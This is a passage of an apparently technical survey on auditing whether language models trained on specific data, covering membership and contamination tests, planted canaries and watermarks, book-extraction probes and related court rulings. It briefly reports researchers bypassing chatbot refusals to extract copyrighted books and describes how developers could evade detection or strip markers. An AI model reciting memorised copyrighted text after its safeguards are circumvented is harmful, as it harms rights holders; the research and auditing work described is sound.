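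This does not apply directly to language models. The 2021 version learned its scoring rule from the accuser's model, while the later one learns it from the model under test. If the publisher's used and unused articles match, a model trained on other financial news would predict both equally well.

Szyller and colleagues also showed how a thief could escape detection. They trained a classifier on the stolen images after altering each one slightly to make it harder to classify, a standard technique for making classifiers robust. The average p-value rose to 0.15, so the test no longer detected the theft, and accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. A developer hiding its use of a dataset might accept the lower accuracy, but a developer that wants to prove it used a licensed corpus has no reason to train this way.

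### Making a held-out set from synthetic text

The publisher can hold back articles before training, but many owners learn they need a held-out set only after the model exists. Zhao and colleagues tried to generate one. Paraphrasing the disputed texts with GPT-4 did not work, because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", and a classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99.

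They had more success with a generator trained on the disputed collection itself. They cut the texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model, on most of them. They gave the generator the opening of each remaining passage, and it wrote an ending. The real endings served as the suspect set and the synthetic endings as the held-out set. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart (AUC 0.52).

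As the calculation above shows, even that difference can produce false positives, so they added a correction. They trained one classifier to separate real endings from synthetic ones using only the text, and another using both the text and membership scores from the model under test. Adding the scores should make the real endings easier to identify if the developer trained on the collection, but not otherwise. The p-value measures how much the second classifier improves on the first.

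On the blog posts, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.01 for the posts used in fine-tuning and 0.13 for those left out. On 16 parts of the Pile, every training set had a p-value of 0.04 or less and every unused set was above 0.05. But four of the unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the 0.1 threshold Maini and colleagues used. Without the correction, the test flagged both used and unused data.

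The generator needs a lot of text to learn from. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave it only 2,000 texts per collection, about the size of a benchmark, a classifier could separate the real endings from the synthetic ones with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, and the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases, worse than chance. With a generator trained on nearly all of each collection, it was right in 23 of 32, and all nine errors were failures to detect training. Synthetic text might therefore help with the restricted biology dataset, which has 100,000 documents but perhaps no comparable papers outside it. A positive result would be some evidence that the model trained on those papers, but a negative result would not be evidence that it didn't.

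### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Comparing a dataset with itself also avoids the problem of matching. Benchmarks usually circulate as a single file with the questions in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability than the same questions in a different order. Both orders contain the same questions, so differences in subject, date or difficulty cannot affect the result.

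Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test that requires only token probabilities. The questions have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that before anyone trained on them, every order was equally likely. If so, and if the model never trained on the file, the published order is just one more random order. The verifier scores it along with $m$ random shuffles and calculates

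$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles more probable than the published order}\}}{m + 1}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ orders. With 99 shuffles, it has a one in 100 chance of coming first, which gives $p = 0.01$. The test's false-positive rate follows from how the verifier did the shuffling and, unlike in most membership tests, does not depend on a sample of non-members.

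This test needs a huge number of shuffles to produce very small p-values, so Oren and colleagues also divide the dataset into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 questions. Within each block, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across all blocks is above zero. This pools weak evidence, as dataset inference does, and about 25 shuffles per block are enough.

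To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. For most of the detected sets, the block version gave p-values of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ or less. In a second experiment, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four. They also tested four widely used open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many combinations they tested.

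The guarantee fails if the published order is not random. A file that is sorted by date, numbered in sequence or has near-identical questions next to each other reads more naturally in its original order, and any competent model will assign that order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical text that could not have contained the benchmarks. They excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the published order appeared more probable under BioMedLM or under GPT-2, which was also uncontaminated. Such checks can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, so Oren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset shuffle it first and say so.

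The test also has no power if the developer trained on the questions in a different order. Developers normally shuffle their training documents, which removes the order of a collection of separate documents but not the order of questions within a benchmark that fits in one document. The test would therefore not work on two million news articles or 100,000 biology papers, but it could work on a set of exam questions about pathogens that had spread across the web as a single file.

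### From a verdict to a list of suspects

If a pooled test finds that the developer used a collection, the owner will probably want to know which documents it used. Niu and colleagues combine three tests in one framework: one for each document, one for the whole collection, and one that lists the documents suspected of being used, with a limit on the expected share of wrong entries.

The framework first combines several scores for each passage into one, using a logistic regression fitted to some documents whose membership the tester knows. The tester compares this combined score with those of passages from known non-members to get a p-value for the passage. The document's score is the average of $\cot(\pi p)$ over its passages. This function is zero for a p-value of 0.5 and very large for a small one, so a document with one passage at 0.001 and seven at 0.5 scores about 40. An ordinary average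 of the p-values would be 0.44, which would hide the one suspicious passage. To get a p-value for the document, the tester compares its score with those of a separate group of unused documents, using the earlier counting formula for single documents.

For the collection, Niu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of document scores with that of the unused documents. They measure the gap with the *energy distance*,

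$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}|U - V| - \mathbb{E}|U - U'| - \mathbb{E}|V - V'|,$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are the scores of two random documents from the collection and $V$ and $V'$ are those of two random unused documents. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Shuffling the labels of the two groups many times shows how large a distance would arise by chance. A t-test responds only to a change in the average, but this test can also detect a change in spread, such as when a few documents score very high and the rest do not.

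The list of suspects comes from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for making many tests at once. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of listed documents that the developer did not use. The tester sorts the $m$ document p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a limit $q$, such as 10%. It then finds the largest rank $r$ at which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

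and lists the first $r$ documents. Suppose that a verifier tests ten biology papers and the five lowest p-values are 0.002, 0.008, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.2. The limits for these ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third paper is under its limit and no later one is, so the list contains three papers. A simple 5% rule would have flagged four.

The limit holds on average over many audits, so an individual list may contain more than 10% false accusations. If the developer used none of the documents, every entry on a list is false, and the procedure guarantees an empty list at least 90% of the time. By contrast, the test in the earlier biology example flagged about 1,000 of 100,000 papers that the developer had never used.

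This protection requires many comparison documents when the collection is large. With 10,000 unused papers, no document's p-value can fall below about 0.0001. For a collection of 100,000 papers and a limit of 10%, the procedure could then list papers only if at least 100 of them scored higher than every unused paper.

#### What the case studies found

Niu and colleagues drew 1,000 random collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents for each setting. The table gives their results for three kinds of data. The last two columns are for collections in which half of the documents were members, with a 5% false-positive rate for the collection test and a 10% limit on false discoveries for the list.

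| Data | Training | AUC for one document | TPR at 1% FPR | Collections detected | Members listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pretraining of Pythia 6.9B | 0.755 | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic texts | Ten passes of fine-tuning | 0.848 | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| HealthCareMagic, medical questions and answers | Two passes of fine-tuning | 0.970 | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

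For the scientific papers, the test detected about three quarters of the collections of 30 papers and all of the collections of 100, but the list included fewer than one in ten of the papers that Pythia had trained on. Even when every paper in the collection was a member, the list included only 11% to 13% of them. A publisher with such a list would have good evidence that the developer trained on the papers on it, but the developer could not use the list to show that it had left out the others. Detection is much less reliable when a developer has used only a small part of a collection. On Cosmopedia, the test detected 9% to 26% of the collections in which a tenth of the documents were members.

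The combined score reached an AUC of 0.755 on scientific papers, which is surprisingly high for single documents. Plain perplexity and Min-K% reached only 0.53 and 0.54 on the same papers, in line with earlier experiments. Because the regression learned from labelled members and non-members, a blind baseline on the same papers would help show how much of the gain comes from memorisation.

#### When the unused documents are not comparable

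All three error limits depend on the unused documents being exchangeable with those in the collection that the developer did not use. Niu and colleagues prove that if the joint distribution of the scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most $\delta$, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$, each limit rises by at most $\delta$. For example, with a $\delta$ of 0.03, a 5% limit on the false-positive rate would rise to at most 8%.

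The result is hard to use because a verifier cannot measure $\delta$ without knowing how the disputed documents would have scored if the developer had not used them. The result also applies to the scores of all the documents together, so a difference too small to notice in one document can add up to a large $\delta$ over thousands. The limit may then no longer rule anything out.

An experiment on the medical records shows how an ordinary mismatch can cause the limit to fail. Niu and colleagues kept the tested records' scores the same and changed the mix of unused records, adding more with long answers. The list then included more true members but also more false accusations. In collections where a tenth of the records were members, the false discovery rate exceeded the 10% limit. Increasing the number of unused records from 1,000 to 10,000 had little effect on collections of 30 records, so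 a larger comparison group would not have corrected for the wrong mix of lengths.

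## Markers planted in data before training

A data owner who acts before releasing a dataset does not need comparable unused documents. The owner adds a *canary*, a random string that appears nowhere else, and later checks whether a model assigns it a higher probability than other random strings. The owner can work out the false-positive rate from how the string was drawn, whereas a test on ordinary text would require retraining a model to estimate it.

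### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues, who rejected membership inference on ordinary text as proof of training, show that a planted string can provide it. In the publisher's case, the test has four steps:

1. The publisher writes down 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. It draws one of them at random and adds it to its articles before releasing them. The other 999 stay unpublished.
3. Once the model exists, the verifier computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
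4. The verifier rejects the null hypothesis if the planted string is among the first $k$.

To see why the false-positive rate is known, suppose the developer did not train on the marked articles. The publisher's draw then had no effect on the model, which would rank the strings in the same order whichever one the publisher had drawn. At most $k$ strings can hold the first $k$ places. (If several tie, the verifier gives them all the worst rank in the tie.) The publisher was equally likely to draw each of the $N$ strings, so the chance that it drew one of those $k$ is at most $k/N$. This is true of every model $f$ that the developer might have trained, so it is also true on average over all of them:

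$$\text{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\Pr_{x}\left(\text{rank}(f,x) \le k\right)\right] \le \frac{k}{N},$$

where $x$ is the string drawn. With 1,000 strings and $k = 10$, the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

This argument holds even if the model predicts some strings, such as those with repeated digits, especially well. If ten such strings fill the first ten places, the publisher still had only ten chances in 1,000 of drawing one of them. A longer list allows a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues give the example of attaching a random nine-digit number to each article. Each number has a billion possible values, and the verifier can rank the real one against a random sample of the others.

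The proof holds only if the publisher chose the string at random and before training. A publisher that waited for the model and then named the string with the lowest loss could accuse anyone. To rule this out, the publisher can publish a *commitment* before training. This is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list and the choice without revealing them. But a commitment does not show that the choice was random, so the verifier should help generate the random number.

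The string must also have no influence on other data the developer might use. An invented character's name would fail this condition because other people write about the character, as the *Harry Potter* example showed. Nobody has a reason to discuss a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code, but other sites may copy the article with the string in it, and a model trained on such a copy will also rank the string highly. A positive result therefore shows that the developer trained on some copy of the marked text, but not where the copy came from.

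### How many copies a random string needs

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the same random characters to the end of many documents and trained small models on them. They measured how many standard deviations the planted string's loss fell below the average for unplanted random strings. Marking more documents lowered the planted string's loss, with little further gain beyond about 200 documents. Using a longer string also made the planted one stand out more clearly, because averaging over more characters made the losses of the unplanted strings more alike.

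As the training data grew, an 80-character string in 256 documents became harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the string hardly changed in a model with 410 million parameters.

Wei and colleagues studied a much larger model, the open 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, by looking for strings that were already in its training data. The web pages it trained on contained *hashes*, computer-generated codes that look random. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at a false-positive rate below 5%. One with 128 characters stood out by ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while those with 32 characters needed more than 100. These figures are a rough guide to how a real canary would perform, because nobody had planted the hashes at random.

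A smaller model gave much weaker results. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted *copyright traps* in books used to train CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another language model had written the traps, many of which were odd or incoherent. Each trap went into a single book, up to 1,000 times, and the model made two passes over it. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing planted traps from unplanted ones, using a reference model:

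| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even at an AUC of 0.748, one trap would typically be weak evidence in a rank test. By the earlier formula, pooling about 14 such traps, each paired with an unplanted one, would give 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. Less predictable traps also worked better, with AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

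BLOOM's size probably explains at least part of the difference. Dilution does not, because the traps were a larger share of CroissantLLM's training data than a hash with 90 occurrences was of BLOOM's. The way Meeus and colleagues placed the traps may also have mattered. With 1,000 copies in an average book, each 2,048-token training sequence from it would contain about ten, and the model could predict the later ones from the first. Wei and colleagues likewise found weak traces of two hashes that occurred many times in one document. A publisher would probably do better to put one copy in each of 1,000 articles.

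### Watermarks spread through the text

A marker can also be a pattern in the wording. In the most common kind of text watermark, a language model rewrites the text. At each position, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, and the model favours green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in ordinary text are green, while watermarked text has many more.

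Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to predict the watermark's green tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, then fed it watermarked text and counted how often its most probable next token was green. When 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark, the p-value was below $10^{-5}$, even though the test used none of the training texts. A second round of fine-tuning on ordinary text weakened the trace without removing it.

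These p-values come from a formula that treats each scored token as independent evidence. Sander and colleagues had to skip repeated phrases to make that assumption reasonable. When they kept the repeats in text generated by a model with no watermarked training data, the average p-value was below $10^{-30}$ instead of the expected 0.5.

#### Comparing a published version with private ones

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) rewrite each document several times with different keys, publish one version and keep the others private. If a developer trained on the published version, its model should predict that version better than the private ones. They tested this by further pretraining Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens with four benchmarks mixed in. The test detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, even though each question appeared only once and each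 benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data.

Those p-values are probably too small. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) ran the test with 1,000 random sets of keys on models that had not trained on the marked data. On one benchmark, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate had an actual rate of 15.8%. The original procedure, which also trims extreme values, exceeded its nominal rate on every model and benchmark tested. A model may find the wording produced by one key easier to predict, and a t-test over hundreds of questions does not account for all of them sharing that key. Randomly choosing the published version separately for each question would avoid the problem.

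#### Ranking the key itself

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, replaced the formula with a rank test. They scored the real key along with a million random ones and calculated the p-value from the real key's rank. They watermarked about 750 documents and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. They could not detect the watermark after one pass over the marked documents, which made up about 0.005% of the training data. In models trained from scratch, the signal was clear after eight passes, and after 16 it reached the smallest p-value the test could give. The signal was weaker when they started from an already trained model.

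Ordinary loss-based tests detected the same documents almost perfectly, even after one pass, but they needed matched unused documents or reference models. Rastogi and colleagues probably detected single copies because their test also measures loss, on the published text itself. The watermark test uses only the colour of the model's top prediction, so it doesn't measure the rest of what the model learned from the text.

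One of the two keys also scored higher than the other in some models that had never trained on its text. The rank test's guarantee holds on average over all the keys an owner could have drawn, so an unlucky draw may cause repeated false alarms across related models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to check candidate keys on clean models first.

#### Markers that show up in ordinary replies

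All these tests need token probabilities or at least the model's top prediction at each position, but Huang and colleagues designed a marker that needs only text output. They draw 250 random pairs of common words and have GPT-5 edit the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then have the suspect model generate thousands of new questions and compare how often the words appear together in the chosen pairs and in all the pairs they did not choose. As in the rank test, the random draw determines the false-positive rate. The test detected fine-tuning on 1,000 marked questions in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level, but Huang and colleagues did not try it on pretraining.

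*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) compares each planted mark with 99 random marks that were never planted. The fine-tuned models reproduced nearly all the planted marks and none of the random ones.

The next table shows how much marked data the main methods used:

| Marker | Parameters | Training | Marked data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
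| Random string (Wei and colleagues) | 70 to 410 million | up to 12 billion tokens | 80 characters in 256 documents | strong in the largest model |
| Existing hashes (Wei and colleagues) | 176 billion | about 366 billion tokens | 32 to 128 characters | reliable above about 90 occurrences |
| Copyright trap (Meeus and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion tokens | 100 tokens, 1,000 copies | AUC 0.748 |
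| Text watermark (Sander and colleagues) | 7 billion | fine-tuning, three passes | 5% of the data | p below 0.00001 |
| Published and private versions (Rastogi and colleagues) | 1 billion | 6.7 billion tokens of further pretraining | about 600 questions, one copy each | p about 0.001 |
| Text watermark with ranked keys (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 10 billion tokens from scratch | about 750 documents, eight passes | clear signal |
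| Word pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 2 to 9 billion | fine-tuning, three passes | 1,000 questions, 3.3% of the tokens | median p below 0.05 |

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Its test for contamination gave a p-value of 0.001 when leaked questions had raised a model's score on a science test by 5%.

### A different marker for each recipient

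Markers could probably also show whose copy of a dataset a developer used. This is an inference from experiments with several data owners, not an established procedure. In the biology example, the government could release its 100,000 documents only to approved laboratories and put a different random string in each laboratory's copy. A verifier would then test new models for every string. If one laboratory's string ranked first, the developer probably used that laboratory's copy.

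Testing many strings requires a stricter threshold. With 50 laboratories and a 1% false-positive rate for each string, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, each string needs a rate of 0.02%, so it would have to rank first among at least 5,000 alternatives.

The strings should interfere little with one another. Wei and colleagues found that random strings from several owners hardly affected each other's detection. Their other marker, which replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, became weaker as more owners used it.

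This approach would also help when a developer used only part of the dataset. If 1% of the documents entered the training data and each contained the string, the model would train on it 1,000 times, well above the number at which BLOOM's hashes became detectable. Testing the documents individually would miss most of them. However, two laboratories could remove the strings by comparing their copies and deleting whatever differed. A positive result would also show only which copy was used, not who used it, since someone might have stolen it from an honest laboratory.

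### Old data, cleaning and cheating

An owner cannot mark copies of data that are already public. The publisher could mark new articles and the files it delivers under the licence, but unmarked copies of its old articles would remain on the web. If the biology papers have already circulated without marker strings, a developer can train on those copies.

Ordinary data cleaning may also remove a marker. Meeus and colleagues point out that removing duplicate documents, as most developers do, leaves markers in place, but removing repeated passages, which takes a lot of computation on a large dataset, would delete them. They also hid a marker in a web page's code and confirmed that a common web crawler collected it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) plants slightly different versions of a marker, which a search for exact repeats would miss.

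A developer that wants to remove markers has an easier task. German and colleagues consider random strings and lookalike letters easy to find and delete. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead add plausible passages about things that do not exist, which are harder to filter out. But a news publisher could hardly print invented facts, and in laboratory protocols they could be dangerous. Rewriting everything with a watermark may also produce wording that the original writers don't accept. When Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers watermarked versions of 40 of their own abstracts, the researchers wanted changes to 12. A developer can also paraphrase the whole dataset again, which may erase any pattern in the wording.

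A developer could also support a false claim of inclusion by training on the publisher's marker strings and leaving out most of the articles. A watermark spread through all the text would make this harder, because the model would have to be trained on much of the text to learn it. Failing to find a marker does not show that the developer excluded the data, since the developer may have removed the marker or trained on too few copies for it to be detected.

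## Testing whether the model can reproduce the text

A publisher that planted no markers in its old articles can still test whether a model has memorised them. In the simplest *memorization probe*, the verifier gives the model the opening of an article and checks whether it continues with the article's own words. The usual version takes a passage of 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as the prompt, and counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. If the passage was in the training data, researchers call a success *extraction*. The probe can run on text output alone and needs no reference model.

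### Why a long exact match is strong evidence

Zhang and colleagues, who accept this kind of evidence as proof of training, treat it as a version of the rank test for planted markers, in which the real continuation competes with every other continuation that would have made sense. Let $P$ be the set of prompts the verifier tries and $U$ the set of plausible outputs. If a model that had not trained on the text would find all of those outputs about equally likely, then

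$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}.$$

Suppose a writer had only two equally good choices for each token in an article. A 50-token passage would then have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, plausible versions. Even a verifier who tried a million prompts would have a false-positive rate below one in a billion.

The formula explains why researchers look for long, unpredictable text and use only a few short prompts. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeats a string that was in its prompt, gives no evidence about its training data. The formula only roughly estimates the error rate, because nobody can count the plausible continuations of a news article and they are never equally likely.

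Standard wording is the most obvious exception. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a partly trained OLMo 2 1B the first 25 tokens of its training documents, the model reproduced the next 25 exactly for many of them, especially software licences and other boilerplate. It could also do this for a file with the same licence that was not in its training data. Short matches are also unreliable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* estimates that 24% of apparent 10-token extractions of Wikipedia text from OLMo 2 are false positives.

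A detailed prompt can also help a model match text it hasn't memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises an experiment that measured how much of the original books fine-tuned models reproduced when expanding summaries into prose. The experiment's control changed the fine-tuning data but not whether the model had originally trained on the book, so it could not show how much of the match came from the summary. A better *negative control* would run the same procedure on books published after the model was trained, where every match is a false positive.

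### Calculating the chance of success

A single attempt can miss text that the model has memorised. Most probes use greedy decoding, which selects the most probable token at every step, so one wrong token can make the rest of the passage wrong. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The model's most probable token was correct 36 times in a row, but the next correct token was only the second most probable, and the greedy output never returned to the passage. When each token was drawn at random from the 40 most probable, according to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

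If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, it fails with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

A verifier with access to token probabilities can calculate $q$ without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the real continuation. For $T$ tokens with an average loss of $L$, the product is $e^{-TL}$. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, $q$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, and 200 attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. The table shows how quickly $q$ falls as the tokens become less probable.

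| Probability of each token | Loss | $q$ for 50 tokens | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.0052 | 194 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.000014 | about 70,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | about $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{15}$ |

The probe measures the same quantity as the plain loss test but with a far stricter threshold, so fewer members pass. A text that passes is much less likely to be a false positive.

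To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the success rates matched the calculated ones. They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters, while unlimited random attempts would have extracted 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The rates level off as attempts increase because the model draws only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it can never produce an email that requires a token outside that set.

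A model given unlimited attempts might also produce some text by luck. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from a spam collection that served as unseen text. The comparison is rough because the two collections contain different kinds of email, but the gap is large.

### Books in open models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was in the training data of Meta's Llama models. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated $q$ for the second half of every window. They counted a passage as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.1%, which requires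 a typical token probability of about 0.87. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall in at least one extracted passage.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the sequences in Books3. The average hides enormous differences between books:

| Book | Model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% |
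| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.8% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | 3.9% |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | every model tested | under 0.4% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but most of the 200 books had a coverage below 2%.

The verifier supplies 50 real tokens for every 50 it tests, so high coverage does not mean that anyone can get the model to produce the whole book. For *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues did generate the whole book from its first few words. Their program repeatedly searched for the most probable continuation and inserted the chapter headings. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

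Prompts with 800 tokens of context instead of 50 revealed much more memorised text, raising coverage of *Beloved* to nearly 80%. Despite the advice to keep prompts short, the longer prompts did not cause false positives in novels that the model could not have trained on. One such novel, published in 2025, gave about 62,000 windows. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a $q$ above about $10^{-15}$, far below the threshold of $10^{-3}$. The size of this gap is more reassuring than the absence of false positives, because the windows overlap so much that they amount to only about 3,000 separate passages.

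The second control used Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The model still reproduced four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including a Bible passage and part of a Barack Obama speech, which the model had probably learned from other sources. Cooper and colleagues reasonably count them as memorised text, but a verifier checking whether the developer used the book would have to count them as false positives, and should remove widely quoted passages before testing.

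#### Lower thresholds

The 0.1% threshold may be much stricter than necessary. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* sets its threshold by comparing a book with a similar document from outside the training data. For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds for 50-token continuations range from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. At $10^{-21}$, the typical token probability is only 0.38. No user would see the model produce such a passage, but a program inside an enclave could measure its probability.

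This makes the probe more sensitive but brings back the problem of finding comparable text. The threshold comes from a matched document rather than a known false-positive rate, so a poor match would make it wrong. With prompts of 200 tokens or more, one passage in the 2025 novel had a $q$ of about $10^{-16}$, which would have passed any of these thresholds. A verifier would at least have to set the threshold using prompts of the same length as in the test.

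### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they reveal few or no token probabilities and may refuse to recite books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025 using only their text output. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked it to continue and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards.

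Because the output often departed from the book and later returned to it, the researchers did not require an exact copy. They counted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
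| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of how much it had memorised of the other chapters. Inside an enclave, a program could calculate the probability of each passage from the weights, so refusals would not matter.

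Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with that novel's characters and plot, but no passage close enough to the original wording to count as a match. Such scenes, like summaries, are weak evidence that a model was trained on the book itself.

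As a negative control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening, but none could continue *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel included in Books3. Outsiders don't know whether the four developers trained on that book, and they can't determine this from the failed probe.

### Memorization in court

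Courts have considered memorisation mainly to decide whether a model, or its output, is an unlawful copy. In November 2025, the Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects music royalties. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the reproduced text and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

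By then the same court had also largely ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates music, in a case about six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that the model contains copies of the songs because they can be extracted from it. It compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also store an imperfect version of the original. The ruling contradicts a British one in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The Suno ruling is not final either, and the court did not have to infer all of the training from the output, since Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development.

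Two American courts have found that training a language model can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Both noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. One of the cases was against Meta, and the plaintiffs included Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, the book with less than 0.4% coverage in every model tested.

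### Training text that the model cannot reproduce

The probe failed on *Sandman Slim* even though the book was in Books3, which Meta used to train its Llama models. It would fail on most other training text too. The result also depends heavily on the model. If a passage counts as memorised when its $q$ is at least 1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 90.9% of *Harry Potter*, while Pythia 12B, also trained on Books3, had memorised 0.4%.

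Larger models generally memorise more, and Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models had usually memorised more of a book than older ones of similar size. Repetition also increases memorisation, as the OLMo 2 experiment showed, and popular books have many copies and quotations on the web. A frontier model might therefore reproduce a famous novel but not an ordinary news article or a biology paper that appeared once in its training data.

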